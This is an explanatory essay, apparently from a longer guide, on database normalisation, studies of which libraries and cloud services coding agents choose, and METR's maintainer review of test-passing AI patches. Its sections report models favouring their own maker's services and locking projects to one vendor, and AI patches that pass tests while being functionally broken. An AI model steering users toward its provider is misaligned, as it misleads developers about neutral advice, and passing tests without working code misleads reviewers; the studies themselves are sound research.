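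A model that already knows the menu has five links and plenty of room can write the flexbox rule without discussing grid, because either would work. A person who asks about the menu wants a decision, and a list of conditions would be tiresome. The choice matters for the cards if their columns have to line up. A developer who accepts the flexbox rule for them has over-relied on the model in the ordinary sense, and may not find out for some time. The page looks correct with eight products in the shop, but when the owner adds a ninth, its card fills the whole width of the container.

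## Normalising database tables

A relational database keeps information in tables, with a row for each item and a column for each kind of fact about it. When a developer asks a model to design a shop's database, part of the task is deciding which columns belong in the same table. Normalising means splitting tables so that the database doesn't repeat the same fact in many rows. It has a mathematical theory, which Edgar Codd began in the 1970s. Once someone has written down the rules the data must follow, a developer can check whether a table is normalised. But the rules come from the business, and a shop can have good reasons to keep a table that isn't normalised.

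### From one table to four

Suppose a shop records its orders like this, with a code for each product and a number for each customer:

| Order | Product | Customer | City | Product name | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1 | C1 | Leeds | Lamp | 2 |
| 1 | P2 | C1 | Leeds | Desk | 1 |
| 2 | P1 | C1 | Leeds | Lamp | 1 |
| 3 | P3 | C2 | Leeds | Chair | 4 |

The shop has four rules:

- order → customer: each order comes from one customer.
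- customer → city: each customer has one city.
- product → product name: each product has one name.
- order, product → quantity: each order has one quantity of each product.

Rules of this form are called functional dependencies. The rule "customer → city" means that rows with the same customer must have the same city. The rule relies on customer numbers because a name wouldn't determine a city. Kent (1983) points out in *A Simple Guide to Five Normal Forms in Relational Database Theory* that two people called John Smith can have different addresses.

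A key is a minimal set of columns that determines the whole row. RPI's *Normalization*, a set of university lecture notes, gives a simple test for one, which is to start with some columns and keep adding the columns they determine according to the dependencies. Order and product together determine the quantity, the product name and the customer, and the customer determines the city, which makes all six columns. Order alone determines only the customer and the city, and product alone determines only the product name, so the key is order and product together.

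This table can cause several problems. If customer C1 moves to Hull, someone has to change three rows, and if they miss one, the table will list two cities for the customer. The shop can't add a new product until somebody orders it, because every row needs an order number. If the shop deletes order 3, it also loses the name of product P3 and the city of customer C2.

The normal forms are increasingly strict conditions that remove these errors. First normal form requires a single value in every cell. The table meets this condition, but wouldn't if order 1 had one row with "P1, P2" in the product column.

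Second normal form requires every column outside the key to depend on the whole key. Product name breaks this condition because it depends only on the product, and customer and city break it because they depend only on the order. To fix this, the shop can split the table into order lines (order, product, quantity), products (product, product name) and orders (order, customer, city). It can then add a product nobody has ordered, rename a product by changing one row, and delete order 3 without losing P3's name.

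The city is still a problem. Customer C1 has two orders, so the new orders table contains "Leeds" twice for the same customer, and deleting order 3 would still lose C2's city. Third normal form rules this out by forbidding a column outside the key to depend on another column outside the key. Splitting the orders table once more gives four tables:

| Table | Columns | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Order lines | Order, product, quantity | Order and product |
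| Orders | Order, customer | Order |
| Customers | Customer, city | Customer |
| Products | Product, product name | Product |

When C1 moves to Hull, the shop changes one row. It can also register a customer before their first order, and delete an order without losing the customer's details.

Boyce-Codd normal form is slightly stricter than third normal form. Whenever some columns determine another column in the same table, those columns must include a key. All four tables meet this condition, as do most tables in third normal form. RPI's example of an exception is a table of American addresses, in which city, state and street determine the zip code, and the zip code determines the city and state. The zip code isn't a key, because one zip code covers many streets. Third normal form allows the table because city and state both belong to a key.

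Splitting the address table into (zip code, city, state) and (zip code, street) stops the city from repeating. But street and city are now in different tables, so neither table alone can show that someone has entered two zip codes for the same street. RPI advises giving up the least important dependencies when a split can't preserve them all. The developer can work out mathematically what each design loses, but still has to choose between them.

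### Can the shop get its original table back?

A split is useful only if it preserves the information in the original table. To recover that table, the database joins the smaller ones by matching rows that have the same value in a shared column. Beeri, Bernstein and Goodman (1978), in *A Sophisticate's Introduction to Database Normalization Theory*, call a join lossless if it returns exactly the original rows for any table that follows the rules. When the only rules are functional dependencies, the join of two tables is lossless if their shared columns determine every column in at least one of them. The orders and customers tables share the customer column, which determines the city, so their join is lossless.

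Suppose a model had split the same columns into (order, city) and (city, customer). Both customers live in Leeds, so the join would pair each of the three orders with both customers and return six rows, three of them false. The split would lose information despite the extra rows, because nobody could tell from them who placed order 3.

For splits into any number of tables, a computer can run a procedure called the chase. It starts with one row for each smaller table, and fills in only the columns that table has. For the good split, the rows look like this:

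| Smaller table | Order | Customer | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | o | c | ? |
| Customers | ? | c | t |

Both rows have customer c, and a customer has only one city, so the missing city in the top row must be t. That row is now complete, which proves that the join is lossless. In the bad split, the two rows share only the city. A city doesn't determine anything else, so the gaps remain and the split fails.

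These answers can be checked. If two developers start from the same dependencies and disagree about whether a table is in third normal form, one of them is wrong, and a short calculation will show which. A table with six columns has only 63 combinations of columns to try. Very large tables can take longer. Beeri and colleagues note that some have so many keys that listing them all takes exponential time.

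### What does the price mean?

The calculation has to start from the right dependencies. Existing rows can disprove a dependency, but they can't show that it will hold for every future row. In the four rows above, only one customer has bought each product, so "product → customer" holds, but nobody would make that a rule, because C2 might order a lamp tomorrow.

Even "customer → city", the rule that each customer has one city, is an assumption. Microsoft's *Northwind 2.0 Starter Edition*, the guide to a sample order database, allows one address per customer but notes that real customers often have separate billing and shipping addresses. If "city" means where the shop sent a particular order, it depends on the order and belongs in the orders table. The word "customer" can also be ambiguous. According to ITPro Today's *SQL by Design*, three people in one company might use it to mean, respectively,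 the firm that buys, the contact person at that firm, and someone who may buy in future.

Prices are the best-known example. Suppose the shop adds a price column to its order lines. The column could mean today's price or the price at the time of sale, and on the day of the sale the numbers would be the same. If it means today's price, each product has one price, so the price depends on only part of the key and the table breaks second normal form. The copies are redundant, and the price should move to the products table. If it means the price at the time of sale, the same lamp can have different prices in different orders, so the price depends on both the order and the product and belongs in the order lines.

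In 1999 Matthew Hagerty took this problem to a PostgreSQL mailing list, in a thread called *Database normalization, can't be done!* His invoices looked up each price in the products table, so after a price change, old invoices showed amounts that nobody had paid. Copying the price onto each invoice line would fix this, but he thought it would break a normal form. One person explained that the invoiced price is a separate fact, which might include a discount, a markup or whatever a salesman had agreed. D'Arcy Cain replied that a design with the copied price is normalised, because things that look alike and have the same name can still be different.

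Tom Lane suggested in the same thread that a database with historical data should treat time as an explicit variable. The shop would keep a dated list of prices for each product and look up the right one by order date. This also works, and if every customer pays the list price, a copy of the price on the order line is redundant. But the order line would still be in third normal form with that copy. Kent explains that the normal forms deal only with repetition inside one table, not with a fact that appears in two.

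Teaching materials therefore give different answers to exercises that look the same. A model answer from the textbook publisher McGraw Hill moves the unit price into the products table because prices "do not change for different orders". Curated SQL (2025) keeps the price on the sale, and says that whether to store old product names as well depends on whether the business cares what a product was called when it sold. Oracle's *Modeling Change* (2015) treats price history as a business requirement. Each answer can be correct if the shop works as the author assumes. A developer who asks a model only where to put the price has not told it how the shop works, which the owner could explain in one sentence.

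### Models with and without the rules

Koh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Normalize Databases?*, tested models on these tasks with a benchmark called DNBench. It has 3,275 samples, and they used 1,285 of them to score the models. They took tables from two public collections of databases and added faults, such as lists in cells and columns that depend on only part of a key. A fifth of the samples were already normalised. Each sample has a reference answer.

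DNBench combines three scores:

- The semantic score is 1 if the model's tables keep every column and the chase shows a lossless join, and 0 otherwise.
- The structural score measures how closely the columns, keys and foreign keys match the reference. A foreign key is a column that refers to another table's key, like the customer column in the orders table.
- The logical score depends on whether the model named the right violations, and on another language model's rating of its tables and explanation.

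The total score is the semantic score multiplied by the square root of the product of the structural and logical scores. For example, a lossless answer with a structural score of 0.64 and a logical score of 0.25 gets 0.4. If its join isn't lossless, it gets 0.

When Koh and colleagues listed the dependencies in the prompt and asked the models to fix every violation, the average total was 0.338. It fell to 0.205 when they withheld the dependencies. The four models were Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 30B, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. All are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the leading models would do.

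The drop between the two conditions is more informative. Without the dependencies, the models had the column names, some sample rows and general advice, such as ignoring coincidences in the data. Koh and colleagues conclude that working out the dependencies is the main bottleneck. That is probably true, but some samples may not contain enough information to work them out. Two of the worked examples in their prompts describe the same eight apartment buildings, each with a short name and a full name. In one, the list of dependencies includes "short name → full name", and the correct answer moves the names into a separate table. In the other, the list omits this rule, and the correct answer is to change nothing. The rows fit the rule in both examples, so without the list a model would have to guess what the owner intended.

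Koh and colleagues found that Qwen3 30B, when not given the dependencies, split 155 of the 257 tables that were already normalised (60%), and 138 of them (54%) when the prompt included worked examples. Its instructions were not to split a table without a clear violation, so it appears to have a habit of splitting whatever it receives. But because the dependencies were withheld, some of the splits may have been reasonable guesses about a rule that the reference answer didn't include.

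Scoring against a single reference can also penalise valid answers. RPI notes that splitting a table into Boyce-Codd normal form can give different results depending on which violation the developer fixes first. Also, if no two products in the shop share a name, the order lines could refer to a product by its code or by its name, and both designs would be in Boyce-Codd normal form with lossless joins. If the reference uses codes, the design with names loses marks for its keys and foreign keys. Under the judging model's instructions, tables may have different names, but "structural mismatches are errors". Koh and colleagues confirmed that their reference answers score 0.99, but this doesn't show how the scoring treats a good alternative.

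The low scores can't all be due to the reference, because the semantic score doesn't use it. Any valid split passes the chase when the model has the right dependencies. With the dependencies in the prompt but no worked examples, Qwen3 passed on only 41% of the tables that violated all four normal forms, and its failures on the rest were real mistakes.

Koh and colleagues then built a system that divides the work into stages. A model lists the dependencies, plans the split and writes the tables, and an ordinary program checks the results and sends errors back. With Qwen3 and no worked examples, the average total rose from 0.248 to 0.499 and the share of lossless answers from 48% to 89%. Needless splits fell to 12 of 257. But the system left 402 of the 1,028 faulty tables (39%) unchanged, while the model on its own left nine.

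The checking program uses the dependencies that the model listed, so if the model overlooks "customer → city", the program will approve a table that repeats the city. Koh and colleagues recommend human review as well as automatic checks before anyone uses such a design. A sensible division would be for the program to check the tables and the shop's owner to check the rules. The owner can easily say whether a customer ever has two addresses, even without knowing what third normal form is.

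### Keeping copies on purpose

Developers sometimes deliberately repeat a fact to make reading faster, which is called denormalisation. Suppose the shop's packing page shows a city beside every order. With the four tables, the database finds the order's customer and then looks up that customer's city. A developer could copy the city into the orders table so that the database can skip the second step. The orders table would no longer be in third normal form, and developers could agree on that but still disagree about whether to copy the city.

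In an invented example, staff and customers read orders a million times a day, and the copies save 0.2 milliseconds per read, or 200 seconds of database work a day. If 100 customers move each day, and each has 50 orders, the shop has to rewrite 5,000 rows in the orders table as well as changing 100 in the customers table. At one millisecond per row, the extra 5,000 writes take five seconds. The copies would save time overall unless a write took more than 40 milliseconds.

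A developer can measure all of these quantities, and should, because lookup time varies with the database product and the size of the tables. But the calculation doesn't show whether the saving matters. Two hundred seconds is less than 0.25% of a day, and nobody will notice a page that loads 0.2 milliseconds sooner. The saving could matter more if most of the reads come in one busy hour and the database is already under heavy load.

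The sums also leave out the harm of a wrong city. If a program updates the copies in the background, someone may read an old one before it finishes. An old city would hardly affect a monthly sales map, but on an address label it could send a parcel to the wrong place. The database can avoid this by changing all 50 rows in a single step, although other work may have to wait. An error can last longer if a developer later adds a second way for customers to change their address and forgets to update the copies. The shop has to decide how much computing time it would use to prevent one lost parcel, and two sensible managers could decide differently.

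A firm requirement can settle the choice. If the packing page has to load within 100 milliseconds, and only the version with copies does so in tests, the developer should use the copies. If the shop must never show an old address, even for a second, the developer can't update the copies in the background.

The usual advice is to normalise first and add copies later if something proves too slow. Microsoft's *Database design basics* recommends recording each fact just once. Codd's aims, quoted in Wikipedia's *Database normalization*, included keeping the design neutral about which queries are common, because that changes over time. The shop's million reads might fall to ten thousand after it redesigns the packing page, but the copies would still need updating. A developer can also add a city column at any time and fill it from the customers table. Removing the column later is harder if the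 copies have come to disagree, because the database has no record of which city is correct.

*Normalization is from the devil*, a developer's blog post, argues against normalisation on the grounds that it became important because storage was expensive, and that modern applications have far more users and data and less time to answer each request. The point about storage is weak, since Kent describes the rules as a way to prevent update errors and inconsistent data, which can occur however cheap storage is. The post also praises a design in which a later price change doesn't affect an existing order, but a normalised design can do this too, by storing the price at the time of sale.

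The argument about speed is better, and Kent accepted it in 1983. He wrote that the normal forms tend to penalise reading and rest on the assumption that people will update every non-key column frequently. He added that there is "no obligation to fully normalize" when performance matters. For a new shop with a few hundred orders, normalising first seems right, because the reads it slows down are too few to notice. The case for normalising is much weaker for an archive of completed orders that people search all day and nobody edits. If the archive's city column records where each parcel went, it doesn't need to change when the customer moves.

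## Choosing libraries and cloud services

Most programs depend on libraries, and many also depend on cloud services, which do jobs such as storing files or sending email on another company's computers. When a developer tells a coding agent to "add caching" without naming a tool, the agent has to pick one. Several tools usually work, as with grid and flexbox. But some belong to companies that compete for customers, and one of those companies may have made the model.

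A cache stores the result of slow work so that a program can reuse it. The shop that fetches exchange rates and keeps each one for an hour needs a cache. An agent can write one in a few dozen lines of code that store each rate and its expiry time in the server's memory. Or it can install Redis, a separate program that several servers can share.

If the shop has one server, visitors won't notice which kind of cache it uses, so the choice is a trade-off. A hand-written cache is simpler, while Redis makes it easier to add servers later. With two servers, a hand-written cache gives each server its own copy of the rates, and two visitors could see different prices for up to an hour. A shop that can't allow this needs Redis or something like it, and a test with two servers would show that the hand-written cache is wrong.

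### What older models picked

In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested eight models that are now old, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One experiment used 525 small Python tasks whose descriptions didn't name the libraries in the reference solutions. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks, and all eight used the same three most often. One of these was NumPy, which does fast arithmetic on large tables of numbers. The models used it in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't use it.

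Python can average three numbers with `sum(x) / len(x)`. NumPy gives the same average, so either version would pass a test, but importing NumPy adds a package to install and keep up to date. Using NumPy may not be wasteful in some of the 192 tasks, since it may suit them as well as the reference solution does. The prompt also told the models to use an external library, although Twist and colleagues found similar preferences with other wordings.

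In another experiment, eight models wrote the first code for five projects that Twist and colleagues considered a poor fit for Python, mostly because Python runs slowly. Each model answered 100 times per project, and Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%). No answer used Rust, a language that developers often choose for speed. For a trading platform that has to respond with very little delay, seven of the eight models used Python more often than any other language.

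Twist and colleagues also asked the models to list the best languages for the same projects. A model's top recommendation matched the language it used most often in only 7 of the 40 combinations, so asking these models for advice was a poor way to predict which language they would use. The mismatch suggests that the models weren't applying their own advice when they wrote Python. Python could still be reasonable for a first version that the developer plans to rewrite.

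Agents that work on existing projects use a much wider range of libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that coding agents had proposed to 1,832 projects. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, but only 1.3% of the proposals added a new one to the project's list of required packages. Twist and Zhang think that the agents' greater freedom and knowledge of the project encourage variety. A simpler explanation for much of the variety is that the agents used libraries people had already chosen. If so, a project's existing libraries act as a convention, which a new project doesn't have yet.

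### What Claude Code picks for a new project

*What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026), from the research firm Amplifying, examines which tools Anthropic's coding agent picks in new projects. The researchers set up four small projects and wrote 100 requests, such as "add user authentication" and "how do i deploy this?", none of which named a tool. Not every request suited every project, which left 270 combinations. They ran each combination three times on each of three models, 2,430 prompts in all, and restored the project after each one. Claude then read the answers and found a main pick in 2,073 of them.

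For some jobs, the models nearly always picked the same tool. GitHub Actions, which runs a project's tests automatically, got 152 of 162 picks, and Stripe got 64 of 70 for payments. For feature flags, which turn a feature on for only some users, Claude Code wrote its own system in 55 of 80 picks. Other choices varied more. When a model received the same prompt three times, it made the same pick each time in 73% of cases. In 136 answers, the model asked a question instead of picking a tool, such as how many background jobs the developer expected. Asking is sensible when the missing fact would change the answer.

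The picks also changed from one model to the next. In the one JavaScript project that needed a library for working with a database, Sonnet 4.5 picked Prisma 79% of the time, while Opus 4.6 picked the newer Drizzle every time. A developer who made the same request after upgrading the model would probably have got a different library, even if the project hadn't changed.

Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, published in July 2026, compared these three models with two newer ones on the same prompts, with 810 responses per model:

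| Model | Training data ends | Custom code, all picks | Hand-written caches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | August 2025 | 11% | 0% |
| Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | 11.8% | 27% |
| Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 13.7% | 33% |
| Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Fable 5 | January 2026 | 21.4% | 57% |

The rise in hand-written caches is large, though each percentage comes from few answers (28 for Fable 5). Some other categories didn't follow the same pattern. Hand-written feature flags, for example, peaked at 78% with Opus 4.6 and were at 71% with Fable 5.

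Fable 5 often gave a reason for its choice. It named Redis as the later replacement for all 16 of its hand-written caches. In one answer, it explained that it wrote the cache by hand because the project ran as a single process and had no Redis or database. This is useful because it tells the developer which fact would change the choice. Fable 5 gave a weaker reason for writing its own sign-in system, saying that the service Supabase "needs an account and API keys only you can create". That explains how the agent could finish without help, but not whether a hand-written sign-in system is good enough for the users. Amplifying advises developers to take a second look at these.

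Amplifying compared the most common picks of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on 248 shared prompts. The models agreed on whether to write custom code or use an existing tool 95% of the time, and on the exact tool 80% of the time. Each model writes custom code in about a fifth of its picks, so two models choosing at random at those rates would agree on the first decision about 67% of the time, well below the observed 95%. Amplifying concludes that models of the same generation tend to make the same choice about whether to write custom code, while their brand preferences vary more. But these two models have the same maker and the same training cutoff, so the comparison can't show which of those factors matters.

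Amplifying has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells tool companies help with measuring and improving how agents find and use their products, and it also offers reports to investors. The July study's claim that a brand preference "can still be won" gives vendors a reason to buy that help.

The firm's headlines have also changed. In February, Ong and Vikati announced that Claude Code "builds, not buys". In July, Amplifying described the same 2,073 picks as the record of "a model that buys". Custom code was the most common single label, ahead of GitHub Actions, but it made up only 12% of the picks. The other 88% were existing tools, so the July description is more accurate, although "buys" is imprecise because many of the tools are free.

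### Measuring bias towards a model's own company

A model can strongly prefer one company's services without favouring its own maker. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) reports that seven models used Google's services in over 78.7% of their speech-recognition programs. Google's services might simply be the best known. To find out whether a model favours its own maker, researchers need to compare its choices with those of other companies' models for the same request.

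*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with a benchmark called VIBench. Its 20 scenarios include storing files, translating text and sending messages between programs, and several companies offer a suitable service for each. Ten of the 13 models tested had a link to one of those companies. The other three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, had no known link and served as the comparison group.

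Bias is the percentage of a model's answers that use its own company's services, minus the average percentage for the three unaffiliated models. Suppose a Google model and the unaffiliated models each answer the same ten requests. The Google model uses Google's services in six answers, and the others use them in two, three and four. The unaffiliated average is three in ten, so the bias is 60% − 30%, or +30 percentage points. A program that uses two companies' services counts as half for each.

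Catal and colleagues collected 15,600 direct answers, in which the model wrote code in a single reply. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in 47.0% of its answers. The unaffiliated models used them in 32.0%, 33.7% and 18.9%, an average of 28.2%, which makes the bias +18.8 points, the largest in the direct test. In another 2,000 runs, models worked as agents and each built a ten-file project. In the four files that matched the direct tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services 71.4% of the time, against an unaffiliated average of 32.2%, a bias of +39.2 points.

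The results for six of the affiliated models show how much they varied:

| Model and company | Own company's share, direct | Unaffiliated average, direct | Bias, direct | Bias, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 47.0% | 28.2% | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 23.8% | 28.2% | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 37.9% | 25.7% | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite (Amazon) | 11.8% | 25.7% | −13.8 | Not tested |
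| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI, counted with Microsoft) | 35.1% | 27.2% | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| Granite 4.0 H Small (IBM) | 3.2% | 0.2% | +2.9 | +2.4 |

Small mismatches in the subtraction come from rounding. In direct answers, six of the ten affiliated models had a clear positive bias, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Nova-2 Lite picked their own companies less often than the unaffiliated models did. All seven affiliated models that ran as agents had a positive bias. In the IBM row, a rate of only 3.2% still suggests bias because the unaffiliated models almost never pick IBM.

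The size of the bias depends on the comparison group. The direct figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash would be +13.3 points against Mistral's model alone and +28.1 against xAI's alone. Catal and colleagues tried every combination of the three, and all the clear positive biases stayed positive.

They don't claim to know the cause. A model may have seen more examples of its own company's services in training, which would have the same effect as a deliberate preference. Seeing the whole project at once doesn't seem to explain why the bias is larger in agents. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all ten files in one reply, without an agent's tools, it used Google for 43.2% of the matching files, compared with 79.0% when it worked as an agent on the same prompts.

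Studies of finished products show similar gaps but are harder to interpret. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) compared OpenAI's coding agent with Anthropic's. Codex picked Statsig, a feature-flag service that OpenAI owns, in 27% of 75 answers, and Claude Code never did. Claude Code picked Bun, a program for running JavaScript, in 63% of 30 answers, compared with 13% for Codex. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, but the tested Claude model's training data ended that August, so the model can't have learned of the purchase from that data. Amplifying warns that the amount of documentation or the mix of training data could produce the same gaps.

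*What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) tested which company's language model coding agents recommend building into an app. Claude Code recommended Anthropic, its own maker, in all 60 of its answers. The agents from two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, never made their own company the top pick when the question was in English. Moonshot's agent most often recommended Claude, in 57% of answers, so Claude was a popular choice, though not a unanimous one, even for an agent from another company.

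Each model in that study ran inside its maker's own software, which adds instructions that the researchers couldn't see. Those instructions could plausibly affect the model's recommendations. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes word-association experiments in which models linked positive words with their own company. When researchers told a model that it was a different one, its preference shifted to match the new identity. Nobody has shown that this happens with cloud services.

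### Why one pick can't show a bias

Suppose Gemini 2.5 Flash stores a shop's product photos with Google. If a reviewer questions the choice, there are good reasons for it, since the service works, the tests pass, and models from other companies often choose Google too. Amazon's storage would also have worked, but that doesn't make choosing Google a mistake.

At the rates that Catal and colleagues measured, Gemini 2.5 Flash would pick Google about 47 times in 100 requests, while an unaffiliated model would pick it about 28 times. Nobody can tell which of the 47 picks are the 19 or so extra ones, because a reviewer could defend any of them in the same way.

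A developer is unlikely to notice the pattern in ordinary work. An unbiased model with a 28.2% chance of picking Google on each request would still pick it at least five times in about one of every eight sets of ten requests. Over 100 requests, 47 picks would be very strong evidence of a difference from that rate. But the developer would have to know that other models pick Google about 28 times for the same requests, and few people send all their work to three more models.

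Reading the agent's reasons may not help either. In some of their tests, Catal and colleagues gave the agents a list of suitable services in an arbitrary order. The affiliated models tested this way picked their own company's service 67.3% of the time when it came first and 30.2% when it came last. A service's position in the list has nothing to do with how well it works, and someone who saw only the finished code couldn't tell that the order had affected the choice.

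A recommendation can still be wrong if it breaks a requirement. In the study of Chinese models, GLM-5.2 usually recommended Mapbox or Google Maps for an app when asked in English, but it recommended the Chinese service Amap in 80% of its answers to the same question in Chinese. One of those answers explained that people can't use Google Maps directly inside China. The request didn't say where the customers were, so the model inferred it from the language. Google Maps is the wrong choice for customers in Shanghai, but the language is a misleading clue when a Chinese-speaking developer is building an app for London.

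A developer who accepts a model's suggestion to use Google Maps for customers in Shanghai is over-relying on the model. Accepting its suggestion to use Google's storage for the photos is not over-reliance, however many developers do it, but together they may send Google a lot of business that it wouldn't have had if they had used another model. Measuring how far the model's suggestions change people's choices could detect this effect, which counting accepted mistakes would miss.

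### When the popular choice is a good one

Models tend to pick popular tools, which are often a good choice. A widely used library has more documentation, more users who have already run into its bugs, and more developers who know how to use it. Popularity may also help the model write correct code. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 3,011 programming problems in each of nine languages and found that they succeeded more often in the mainstream ones. A developer who has a model write most of the code can therefore expect more mistakes in a rare language.

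The popular choice is a good default when the project needs a tool of that kind, no requirement favours another one, and it would be easy to replace later. A small shop that needs to take card payments can default to Stripe, as long as Stripe operates in its country. NumPy isn't a good default for averaging three numbers, because that doesn't need a library. For the trading platform, speed is a requirement, so the developer should measure whether Python is fast enough.

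Popular tools can also become more popular because models handle them well. Gu and colleagues describe a loop in which models do better with tools that appear often in their training data, developers choose those tools for that reason, and the next models train on the resulting code. This is a concern for people who make new tools, and perhaps for everyone in the long run, but it gives a developer with a deadline little reason to choose a tool that the model handles badly.

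Models don't always pick the popular option, either. Ong and Vikati found that Claude Code never picked Redux, a well-known library for keeping track of an app's data, in 88 answers about that job, though it mentioned Redux 23 times. The move from Prisma to Drizzle was also towards a newer tool. A developer who accepts a pick because "everyone uses it" should check public download figures, which takes a minute.

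Popularity doesn't explain the results of VIBench very well. The unaffiliated models have also learned from code in which some services are more common than others, so subtracting their average removes most of that effect, though Catal and colleagues say it can't remove all of it. Still, the 18.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash are in addition to the share that Google gets from models with no link to it.

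### The cost of changing later

Some choices are easy to undo. Fable 5 put one of its hand-written caches behind a small set of functions, so a developer could replace it with Redis without changing the rest of the program. Cloud services can be harder to leave. Each company has its own commands for storing a file or sending a message, so switching companies means changing every part of the program that uses them. Developers call this dependence on one supplier lock-in.

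Catal and colleagues tested whether an agent's first choice of company carries over to later jobs where it doesn't need to. In each ten-file project, four of the later files did separate work. For example, one project began by writing and searching a program's logs, and later files summarised them, translated them, checked them for unsafe text and prepared them for searching by meaning. In one set of runs, Amazon's Nova Pro and the models from DeepSeek and xAI all used Amazon for the logs. Nova Pro then used Amazon for all four later jobs, while the other two models used other companies for all four.

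The effect was strongest in Gemini 2.5 Flash. When its first file used Google, Google's average share of the four later files was 90.3%. In the scenarios where both Gemini 2.5 Flash and the unaffiliated models started with Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed with it 91.7% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the unaffiliated models.

A developer could reasonably prefer Nova Pro's project to the other two because it stays with one company. The shop gets one bill and has one set of passwords to protect, and its staff need to know only one company's services. But consistency doesn't fully explain the models' choices. In another test, Catal and colleagues chose the company for the first file themselves and supplied the code. Three affiliated models stayed with that company in 78.2% of the later work when it was their own, and in 50.3% when it was a competitor.

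It takes a long time to check how much this costs, since that depends on whether the shop ever wants to leave, perhaps because prices rise or the service closes. Catal and colleagues didn't measure it. The cost may grow if agents start to supply the whole platform. According to Amplifying, OpenAI's Dots agent builds apps on OpenAI's own platform by default instead of separate services. A shop that left would then probably have to replace several things at once.

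A developer can reduce the risk before the agent starts by naming the company to use for each job, or by asking the agent to keep all the commands for each service in one file. Under the second approach, the shop with the product photos would have one file to rewrite if it left Google, but it would still have to copy the photos.

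## Code that passes its tests but is refused by reviewers

A developer working alone can keep whatever code a model writes, but in a shared project someone else usually has to approve it. Contributors to open-source software propose each change as a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people who run the project, reads it and either merges it into the project's code or asks for changes.

Maintainers care whether a change works, but they also object to code that is hard to read, breaks a project convention or seems likely to cause problems later. Their decisions therefore show some of what tests miss. It is harder to tell how much of that is taste, because a maintainer may refuse a change over a bug, a convention, a prediction of later problems or a preference.

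### METR's blind review

In March 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published a study by Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush, who examined patches for SWE-bench Verified. They recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

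The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 patches by people, all of which the projects had already merged. They knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and they gave a main reason for any refusal.

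The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches (32 of 47), so the researchers divide every score by 68%. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%.

The models' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below their test score with this adjustment, and 34.9 points below without it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Without the adjustment, the maintainers accepted about four in ten of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with nearly seven in ten of the human patches. METR summarizes the adjusted result as maintainers refusing roughly half of the passing AI patches, though these averages suggest slightly over 40%.

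The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its larger gap could be due to the project's stricter standards or to that reviewer being stricter than others.

The researchers assumed the maintainers would refuse any patch that failed the tests. To check this, the maintainers looked at 31 failing patches for 27 tasks and found a valid patch for only one task. But the sample wasn't random, and the audits described earlier found many tests that were too strict, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

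### Broken code and poor code

The maintainers could choose among three reasons for refusing a patch: it didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's standards. The first two are functional failures that better tests could in principle catch. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, the study attributes "a meaningful chunk" of the refusals to basic functional errors. This fits the earlier evidence that many faulty patches pass the benchmark's tests.

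The mix of reasons for refusal changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more functional errors among its passing patches. Many attempts that would have failed the tests with earlier models passed with Claude 4 Opus, and the maintainers complained only about their quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

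"Quality" covers several kinds of complaint, as these invented comments show:

| Maintainer's comment | Kind of question | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "We indent with four spaces here." | Convention | The project's style guide |
| "This will be hard to extend." | Slow to check | Later changes, or a trial change now |
| "It's faster, but nobody will be able to read it." | Trade-off | A decision about what matters more |
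| "I'd call this `total`, not `amount`." | Matter of taste | Nothing, unless the team sets a rule |

A maintainer who ticked "code quality" could have meant any of these, so the category is not a measure of taste.

Refusals in ordinary work are even harder to interpret, because a refused pull request may contain good code. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 pull requests from coding agents that open-source projects had turned down. Only 35.7% showed a clear technical failure. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicating someone else's change or sitting untouched for too long, and 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

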